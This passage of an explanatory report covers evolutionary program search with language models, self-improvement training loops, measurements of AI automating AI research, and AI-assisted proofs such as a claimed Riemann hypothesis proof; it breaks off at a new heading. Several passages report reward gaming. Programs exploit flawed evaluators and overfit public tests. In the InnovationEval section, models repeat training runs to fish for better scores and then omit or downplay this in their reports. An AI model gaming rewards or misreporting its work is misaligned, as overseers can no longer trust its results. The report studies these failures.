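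This proves little about practice, because someone has to write the chess engine first. Once the engine exists, running it through a language model only makes it slower and less reliable. A chess engine may execute billions of instructions per move, while a model that gets each instruction right 98% of the time, with no checker, usually fails within 50 instructions. A scaffold is only interesting if the model contributes something that the scaffold's programmers didn't already have, for example by writing the program itself.

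### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In evolutionary search, the model writes the program. DeepMind introduced the method in FunSearch and extended it in AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) explains it with the problem of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. The traditional approach starts with a random network and keeps any small change that improves it. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead change a program that builds the network. Many of the best mathematical objects can be described in short code, so searching among programs favours them over messy networks that are only slightly worse.

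An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs a program and scores the result. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It selects some of the better programs from its pool.
2. A language model reads these programs, together with any advice from the user, and writes a modified version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
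4. Programs with high scores join the pool and become the basis for later ones.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a variant in which each program is itself a search method. The evaluator gives the program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of quick attempts. Early programs tend to explore widely, and later ones tend to make fine adjustments. In another variant, the program must work for problems of any size, which is harder but can reveal a general formula.

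FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10–20 lines and needed millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code and needs only thousands. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the language model's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas TTT-Discover trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve.

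Google DeepMind (2025) reported at AlphaEvolve's launch in May that the system had matched the best known solution in about 75% of more than 50 open problems and improved on it in 20%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Georgiev and colleagues then expanded the list to 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8.

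Each of the 23 improvements beat every answer people had published, which looks like the super-strong grade of superhuman, though a record also depends on how hard people have tried. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months of work. He and his colleagues got comparable results in a day or two, though they weren't experts in many of these fields. So AlphaEvolve's clearest advantage was its speed and breadth. In 2025 Georgiev and colleagues thought it was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights.

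### What people contributed

Some of AlphaEvolve's success came from its users. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a small Nikodym set, which is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The plane has $q^2$ points, and without hints AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ of them. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, but they didn't tell it how to build one. AlphaEvolve soon found such sets. More generally, it did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

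*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians often changed their goals and evaluators as they learned what AlphaEvolve did with them.

Researchers also had to watch for reward gaming, in which a program gets a high score without solving the problem. Some programs returned an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in evaluators that test a condition, such as whether a function is positive, only at selected points. When a scaffold makes thousands of attempts, it becomes more likely to find a flaw in the evaluator as well as a correct answer.

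### Simpler methods on the same problems

It is hard to tell how much of a new record came from the evolutionary search. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a $20 budget for each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's launch.

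Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling with earlier programs did so on six. Sampling with earlier programs also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Both simple methods did badly on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, compared with 438 for both simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. Budget or expert advice may account for the difference, but more elaborate search may also be worthwhile on this problem.

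How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Prompts mattered too: ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in three runs out of three when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them.

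Another test removes the language model. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, wrote packing problems as equations and inequalities and gave them to general-purpose optimisation software, usually for about four hours at a time. They found many new best known packings, and in earlier work they had improved on some of AlphaEvolve's. For these problems, AlphaEvolve's records are stronger evidence of how little people had used existing software than of the limits of human mathematics. Experts still had to work out the equations, and packing circles inside ellipses took a new formulation. Berthold and colleagues also mention a case in which OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, ended up with a program that called a standard optimisation routine, an approach that an optimisation expert might have chosen.

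In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from evolution. They compared their full open-source system with a version that used only basic evolution and one that used none, in which the model received the same starting program every time. The full system did best on every problem. When packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, basic evolution needed more than twice as many attempts to catch up with the full system. But the margins were tiny. For 32 circles, the full system's radii added up to 2.9396, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.9379.

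These results are compatible with those of Gideoni and colleagues, whose better simple method also shows the model earlier programs. Both studies suggest that this kind of feedback helps, but they differ on whether the more elaborate components add much beyond it. Assumpção and colleagues used a fairly small open-weight model in these tests, while Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the simple methods. A weaker model may need more help from its scaffold, which could explain the difference.

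### What changes during an evolutionary search?

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined every edit made during the agents' runs. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four open-source systems and five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

The most common type of edit adjusted the program's numerical settings, but other types were more likely to help. An edit that brought in an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds of raising the score. The ratio was 1.61 for edits that made the program more efficient and 1.55 for those that changed its basic structure. The library figure rests on only 104 edits. A language model labeled the edits by type, and its labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators, except for libraries. If the library figure is roughly right,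 some of the largest gains came from giving the program better tools.

Much of the remaining work was repetitive. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted from an earlier version of the program, usually about five rounds before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The growth suggests that the systems were increasingly repeating earlier work without making progress, although restoring a line can be a sensible way to undo a bad change.

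Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust their numerical settings, with only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best result of the whole run. The language model seems to have been most useful early on, when it found a good structure, and an ordinary optimiser could have done much of the later work.

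In the programming contests, some of the apparent progress was overfitting. The systems could see their scores on public tests, but the contest judges used private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem where OpenEvolve's private rating rose by 1,606 points, ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 even though its public score rose. A checker that covers only part of a task can therefore reward changes that make the program worse.

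### Do stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary?

The evidence so far suggests that stronger models need fewer attempts and simpler scaffolds, but it is indirect. A direct test would run successive generations of models with and without the same scaffold. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on a fairly easy problem with two language models, one of which cost 15 times as much for input and 30 times as much for output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so it still cost less overall. For Nikodym sets, though, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Using a cheap model occasionally in a run with expensive ones sometimes improved the result, perhaps because the cheap model suggested different ideas.

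Assumpção and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when packing 26 circles. Their small open-weight model beat AlphaEvolve's result after about 900 calls, which cost $6. Gemini 2.5 needed only about 400 calls, but they cost $35. *EvoX* (2026) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of seven problems within 100 rounds, using the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. EvoX also uses a different search method, so the newer models may not be the only reason for its results.

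Scaffolds designed for one task seem most likely to become unnecessary. In the database experiments, after finetuning, ReViSQL needed only trial queries and a vote to beat several elaborate scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which task-specific scaffold designs made a negligible difference to the whole system's abilities. A stronger model can also learn to plan and review its work without instructions from a scaffold. But it still needs software to run its code, report whether a test passed, and store files too long for it to read at once.

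Models can also be trained to use the scaffolds that remain. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 27 billion weights on artificial exercises that imitated the situations it would face inside an RLM. On difficult tasks with long inputs, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same scaffold and used about half as many tokens.

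## Can gains from search be trained back into the model, again and again?

With a good checker, a scaffold can get better answers from a model than the model gives on its first try. A developer can then train the model on those answers so that its first tries improve, and repeat the search with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by training its network to predict the choices of its own search. If the same loop works for language models, they could improve beyond what they learned from human writing.

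Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 10% of its tries. With 16 tries per problem and a perfect checker, it solves about 81% of them. If training raised its first-try rate to 81%, it would solve practically all of them with another 16 tries. It would then have nothing left to learn from the set, so the next round of training would need harder problems.

The total gain from repeated rounds depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale, and each later round adds 70% as much as the one before, the total gain never passes $10/(1-0.7) \approx 33$ points. If each round adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit.

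### From Hex to olympiad proofs

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this method expert iteration in 2017, when they applied it to the board game Hex. A slow search chose strong moves, a network learned to imitate them, and the improved network made the next search stronger. Their program started from random play and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues brought the idea to written reasoning in 2022 with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model answers a set of questions with its working shown, and the researchers keep the working that led to right answers. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer and writes working that leads to it. The researchers finetune the original model on everything they kept, then repeat the process with the new model. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, a model with 6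 billion weights reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model finetuned to answer directly. That nearly matched a finetuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On school mathematics, STaR got only 10.7%. RLVR is much the same loop in smaller steps, updating the weights after every batch of rollouts.

STaR checks only the final answer, so it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. DeepMind's AlphaProof avoided this by writing its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A language model first translated ordinary mathematics problems into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on the ones it found, which let it prove harder statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a geometry program,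 it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the contest problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

All these systems started from problems that people had written, except for Hex, which needed only the rules of the game. Two methods from 2025 have the model write its own problems. In Absolute Zero, a model invents small programming puzzles, such as working out what a program will print, and then tries to solve them. Running the program gives the right answer. If the model solves a puzzle on a fraction $s$ of its tries, the reward for inventing it is $1-s$, or zero if $s$ is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the model can only just solve. On average across programming and mathematics tests, a 7-billion-weight model trained this way slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens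 of thousands of human-chosen problems.

R-Zero trains a model without a checker. One copy of the model writes mathematics problems, and another tries to solve each one several times. The solver's most common answer is treated as correct, and the writer gets the highest reward when the solver gives that answer half the time. Three rounds raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by about 6.5 percentage points, but most of the gain came in the first round.

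### Training a model on a single problem

AlphaProof also trained during the test itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) describes how AlphaProof had a language model write easier problems related to the one it faced, and practised on those first. The paper's own method, TTT-Discover, trains directly on the target problem. The paper also includes runs of the same model with its weights fixed, which makes it an unusually direct test of what training adds to search.

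TTT-Discover keeps a pool of solutions, as evolutionary search does, and repeats four steps:

1. The software picks eight starting points from the pool.
2. The model writes 64 new attempts from each, or 512 in all.
3. A checker scores them.
4. Training shifts the weights towards the highest-scoring attempts, and the good solutions join the pool.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Fifty rounds add up to 25,600 rollouts and cost about $500 per problem.

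Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, but a researcher looking for a record needs only one very good solution. Suppose one approach always scores 10, while another scores 100 one time in twenty and otherwise 0. The second averages only 5, so ordinary training would drop it. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$\log E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the score and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. At $\beta = 0.01$, the average of $e^{\beta R}$ is 1.11 for the safe approach and 1.09 for the risky one, so the safe one still wins. At $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are 2.7 and 1,102. No single value of $\beta$ worked well throughout, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust it for each starting point by limiting how far the weighting can move the model.

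The software chooses starting points in the same spirit. It ranks each solution $s$ in the pool by

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the best score reached from that solution, $P$ depends on the solution's rank in the pool, $n$ is the number of times the software has built on it, $T$ is the total number of such expansions, and $c$ sets how much the software explores. A decent solution that the software has rarely built on gradually moves up the list. Game-playing programs use a similar rule, but with the average result instead of the best.

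These are the main results. In the column for fixed weights, the same model made 25,600 independent attempts:

| | Best human | Best earlier AI | Fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
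| Kernel on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| Kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder production contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |

The kernel is a low-level program for a matrix operation used in predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover's version ran about twice as fast on the A100 as the best entry in a competition for experts, even though it was timed only on the H100 during training. The organisers found its strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. On a second kernel task, TTT-Discover did not beat the top person by a statistically significant margin.

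The AtCoder results are much closer. TTT-Discover would have won the fishing-net contest by 65 points out of 567,000, or about 0.01%, but it started from another AI system's program that would have come fifth. In the production contest, it started from scratch and beat the best human score by 0.09%. Both contests were already over, so nobody could respond to its entries, and the human contestants had worked to a deadline.

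The Erdős problem is to divide the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve was 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement over the human record. But the model with fixed weights also beat AlphaEvolve here, so training isn't necessary for every record.

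Another experiment separates the effects of training and search. The researchers timed the H100 kernel on their own equipment and gave every version the same number of rollouts. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Runtime in microseconds | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained for the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
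| Trained for the best score | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, and training did almost nothing without it. When the model did build on earlier solutions, training for the best score cut the runtime by another 42%. That was enough to pass the best person, which training for the average score would not have been. With fixed weights, both the average and the best results stopped improving during the run. These figures are from one run of each version on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning could have helped the weaker versions.

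They also ran OpenEvolve with the same model and budget. It did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematics problems, and worse than independent attempts on the Erdős problem. But its long prompts used up the model's limited input and cut many answers short, so this comparison is weaker evidence about evolutionary search than the table above.

### Keeping what the search has learned

TTT-Discover trains the model for a single problem, then starts again from the original model for the next one. To carry the gains over, *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finetuned models with 2 to 9 billion weights on records of a 397-billion-weight model's evolutionary searches on 371 tasks. Each training example contains an existing program, its score and other feedback, and the new version the large model wrote. On 22 tasks left out of the training, the finetuned models did 10.22%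 better on average than the originals when used in the same kind of search.

Some of what a model learns from searching on one problem therefore helps with others. But Lee and colleagues distilled from a much larger model, and did so only once. To repeat the gains in a loop, the trained models would have to run the next searches themselves and produce better examples than the larger model did.

### Rewriting the training text

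Cotton-Barratt describes a version of the loop that needs no checker, and calls it "the slow, boring path to superintelligence". If a model's answers get better the longer it thinks, a developer can have it think at length about many subjects and train the next model on the results. The new model's quick answers would be about as good as those the old model reached after long thought. If the new model also reflects more effectively, the process can repeat. He compares this to the way people in the 21st century are in many ways smarter than people in the 11th.

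In 2023 he estimated that one such upgrade would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. He assumed that GPT-4 had learned from a petabyte of text, which would have cost about $10 billion to generate at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4. A developer might need to replace only a small part of the text, and would pay less than the retail price. But demand could make computing power more expensive, and the model would have to generate a lot of discarded reasoning for every finished sentence. He guessed that each upgrade might be worth years or decades of human progress in how to think, but said this guess could be very wrong.

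Both starting figures now look too high. A petabyte is about 250 trillion tokens at four bytes per token, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. His $10 billion comes to $40 per million tokens. TTT-Discover's $500 paid for about 410 million generated tokens, or $1.20 per million, including the training. At that price, 15 trillion tokens would cost $18 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports on research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

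The cost of the thinking behind each text matters much more. If every thousand tokens took as much search as one TTT-Discover problem, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would cost $7.5 trillion. A million answers with that much search behind each would cost $500 million, which is within Cotton-Barratt's range. That many examples can be enough to make a difference, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 for one stage of R1's training. Developers can also now add a smaller amount of reasoning data in mid-training instead of replacing the whole corpus.

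So money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The argument depends more on whether long reflection keeps producing better text in subjects where nothing outside the model can correct its mistakes.

### What could stall the loop

When a model checks answers no better than it generates them, the answers it trains on can become less accurate. In R-Zero, the solver's most common answer was right for an estimated 79% of the problems in the first round, but only 63% by the third, because the problems had become harder. Training on the most common answer can also make a mistake permanent, because each round makes that answer more common, and after a few rounds the model may always give the same wrong answer.

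A checker removes this problem, but not every subject has one. TTT-Discover also needs a score that can improve gradually. If an answer can only be right or wrong, the method has no partial successes to build on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the main work still to do is extending the method to such problems and to subjects without a checker.

Even with a checker, the developer has to be careful about which outputs to train on. In the searches that Lee and colleagues recorded, only 39% of the steps they kept had improved the score, while 41% had lowered it. They tested the effect of including the bad steps:

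| | Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4036 | 1.5177 | 0.8980 |
| Trained on improving steps | 0.3812 | 1.5154 | 0.9001 |
| Trained on all steps | 0.4921 | 1.5186 | 0.8789 |

Lee and colleagues first removed steps that turned a working program into a broken one, so the remaining steps were not obviously bad. Training on all of them still left the model worse than it was at the start on all three problems.

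Without a filter, repeated training also loses rare material. Suppose one document in a thousand uses a certain method, and each new model trains on a thousand documents from the previous one. There is a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) that none of those documents uses the method, and then no later model can learn it from its predecessor. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of decline in language models in 2024 under the name "model collapse". Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models largely avoid it if developers add the new text to the original human text instead of replacing it.

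Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even with good filtering, and some of the lost approaches might have turned out better after more work. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the programs in a TTT-Discover run differed from one another. On a circle-packing problem, their measure fell from 294 early in the run to 158 in the third quarter, then recovered to 250. On the Erdős problem, it also dipped but ended higher than it began.

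Their remedy adds a small network that tries to predict how the model's internal state will change after each token. Training gives the model a bonus for picking a token that wasn't its first choice if the resulting change is hard to predict. Averaged over three runs, this beat ordinary reward-based training on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18.3% on one of them. The programs were also more varied, but Feng and colleagues do not claim that different code means different ideas, or that variety caused the improvement.

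The last obstacle is a shortage of suitable problems. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from 15 to 355, their models improved by 14.1% on new tasks. But good tasks are hard to produce in bulk, because each needs an evaluator, often designed by an expert, and must be hard enough to require a real search. Lee and colleagues took theirs from existing benchmarks. Absolute Zero can generate any number of tasks, but only ones that can be checked by running a short program.

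No published experiment described here has repeated the loop of search and training many times without human data and kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo Zero came closest, but language models have its advantages only in parts of mathematics and programming.

### When models do the research

The loop described so far changes a model's answers but not the method used to train it. In a wider loop, models also work on the methods, data and software used to build their successors. Cotton-Barratt considered the narrow case of models improving their own scaffolding, and guessed that the returns would not quite be high enough for a runaway process. He thought a mixture was more likely, in which better scaffolding, training and chips all speed each other up.

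Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point. In September 2026, it proposed a way to track its progress in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

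The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how much AI contributed on a six-level scale from none to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the model does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of it.

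The rise since February is too large to be only a matter of definitions. But Claude rated its own contribution, and a share of tasks is different from a gain in speed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explain why with Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. Making 26% of the work a hundred times faster would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.35. At 90% the factor is 9.2, and at 99% it is about 50. The last few tasks that people still have to do matter more than all the earlier ones.

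The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic is improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

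If the true figure is near two, the tasks that Claude leads can't account for all of it, assuming that these 26% of tasks take roughly 26% of the time. Even doing them instantly would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.35. Most of the help would then have to come from work that people still lead. This matches METR's finding, as Globaia summarises it, that AI mainly assists researchers and cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training.

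*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can do a whole project by themselves. A model had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper it had never seen. The published method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, so the test was about the kind of loop this section describes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

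On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also slowed training, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Sol seems to have developed the method by combining techniques it already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models gamed the reward by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

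The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method from memory. This suggests that carrying out a long project is difficult, as well as having the idea. The evaluation covers only one paper so far, and Owen and Bye think models would have done far worse a year earlier.

Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result with a different test. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), they gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, were slow to abandon failing approaches and drifted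 from their instructions.

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with 2.3 times less experimental computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 24 experts were split across the eight problems, so the model beat the best of about three people on each, which is a much lower bar than the best in the field. The 2.3 figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

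Even the rate of progress on this test depends on the measure. The leading models have doubled their performance every three months since December 2025, as measured by compute saved. Their final scores double only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates can differ because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better score may correspond to a large saving in compute.

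Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for models. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked six models for research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked broad directions similar to the researchers' but fell far behind them on specific approaches. This comparison partly measures how well a model predicts other people's choices. A proposal that nobody pursued could still have been good, but someone would have to carry out the research to find out.

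## Where have models passed the best people on checkable problems?

Models may still find it hard to choose what to work on, but mathematics has many problems that people have already chosen, and a computer can check a proof. In autumn 2026, models proved several theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They have also beaten experts at some tasks in cryptography and programming. A correct proof of an open problem counts as super-strong almost by definition, because nobody had a better answer. It is harder to tell how much people helped and what made the models good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed very little about the training and scaffolding behind their recent theorems.

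### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, $\mathrm{li}(x)$, estimates how many there are up to $x$. Up to a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error stays small however far we count. For every $x$ from 2,657 upwards,

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi},$$

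where $\pi(x)$ is the true number of primes. At a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the count.

Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Bernhard Riemann linked the irregular pattern of the primes to the Riemann zeta function. This function extends the sum $\zeta(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \cdots$ to complex numbers. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of $s$ is exactly ½. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for more than five-twelfths of the zeros and confirmed it by computer for the first 12 trillion, but neither result rules out an exception among the higher zeros.

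On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version written for people. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. So everything depends on the checker. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

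1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Lean's own kernel, the small program that checks each step, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written.

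The fourth check guards against a kind of reward gaming that some people had worried about, in which a model exploits a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had just finished a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, but that he hasn't seen a model try to exploit one unless someone told it to.

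Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model, Alpöge. It took months of repeated work, whereas most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in early October came from a single prompt. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The super-strong result is therefore the joint work of an expert and a model, and doesn't show that the model could have found the proof alone. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the internal model Alpöge used.

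Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. If those problems can be fixed, a person working without AI may also have been close to a proof.

### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant and the permanent each turn a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with $a, b$ in the first row and $c, d$ in the second, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both add up every product that uses one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a 50×50 determinant takes about 80,000 steps with the usual classroom method, while the best known method for a permanent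 of the same size takes more than $10^{16}$.

In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture now written as VP ≠ VNP. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas for which the number of additions and multiplications needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains how the conjecture relates to the more famous P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Proving VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because an ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, which allows more possible shortcuts.

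People had made only partial progress. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved the kind of limit needed, but only for calculations with a fixed number of layers of additions and multiplications.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof without that restriction. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. About four hours later, OpenAI published its own proof, also with a Lean version. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

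This is better evidence about what models can do by themselves than the Riemann proof is, because Anthropic doesn't mention a mathematician guiding the search. Someone still picked the problem, and Anthropic may have tried many others without success. We also don't know whether the model worked alone or inside a scaffold that ran thousands of attempts, so we can't tell how much finetuning and scaffolding each contributed.

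### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

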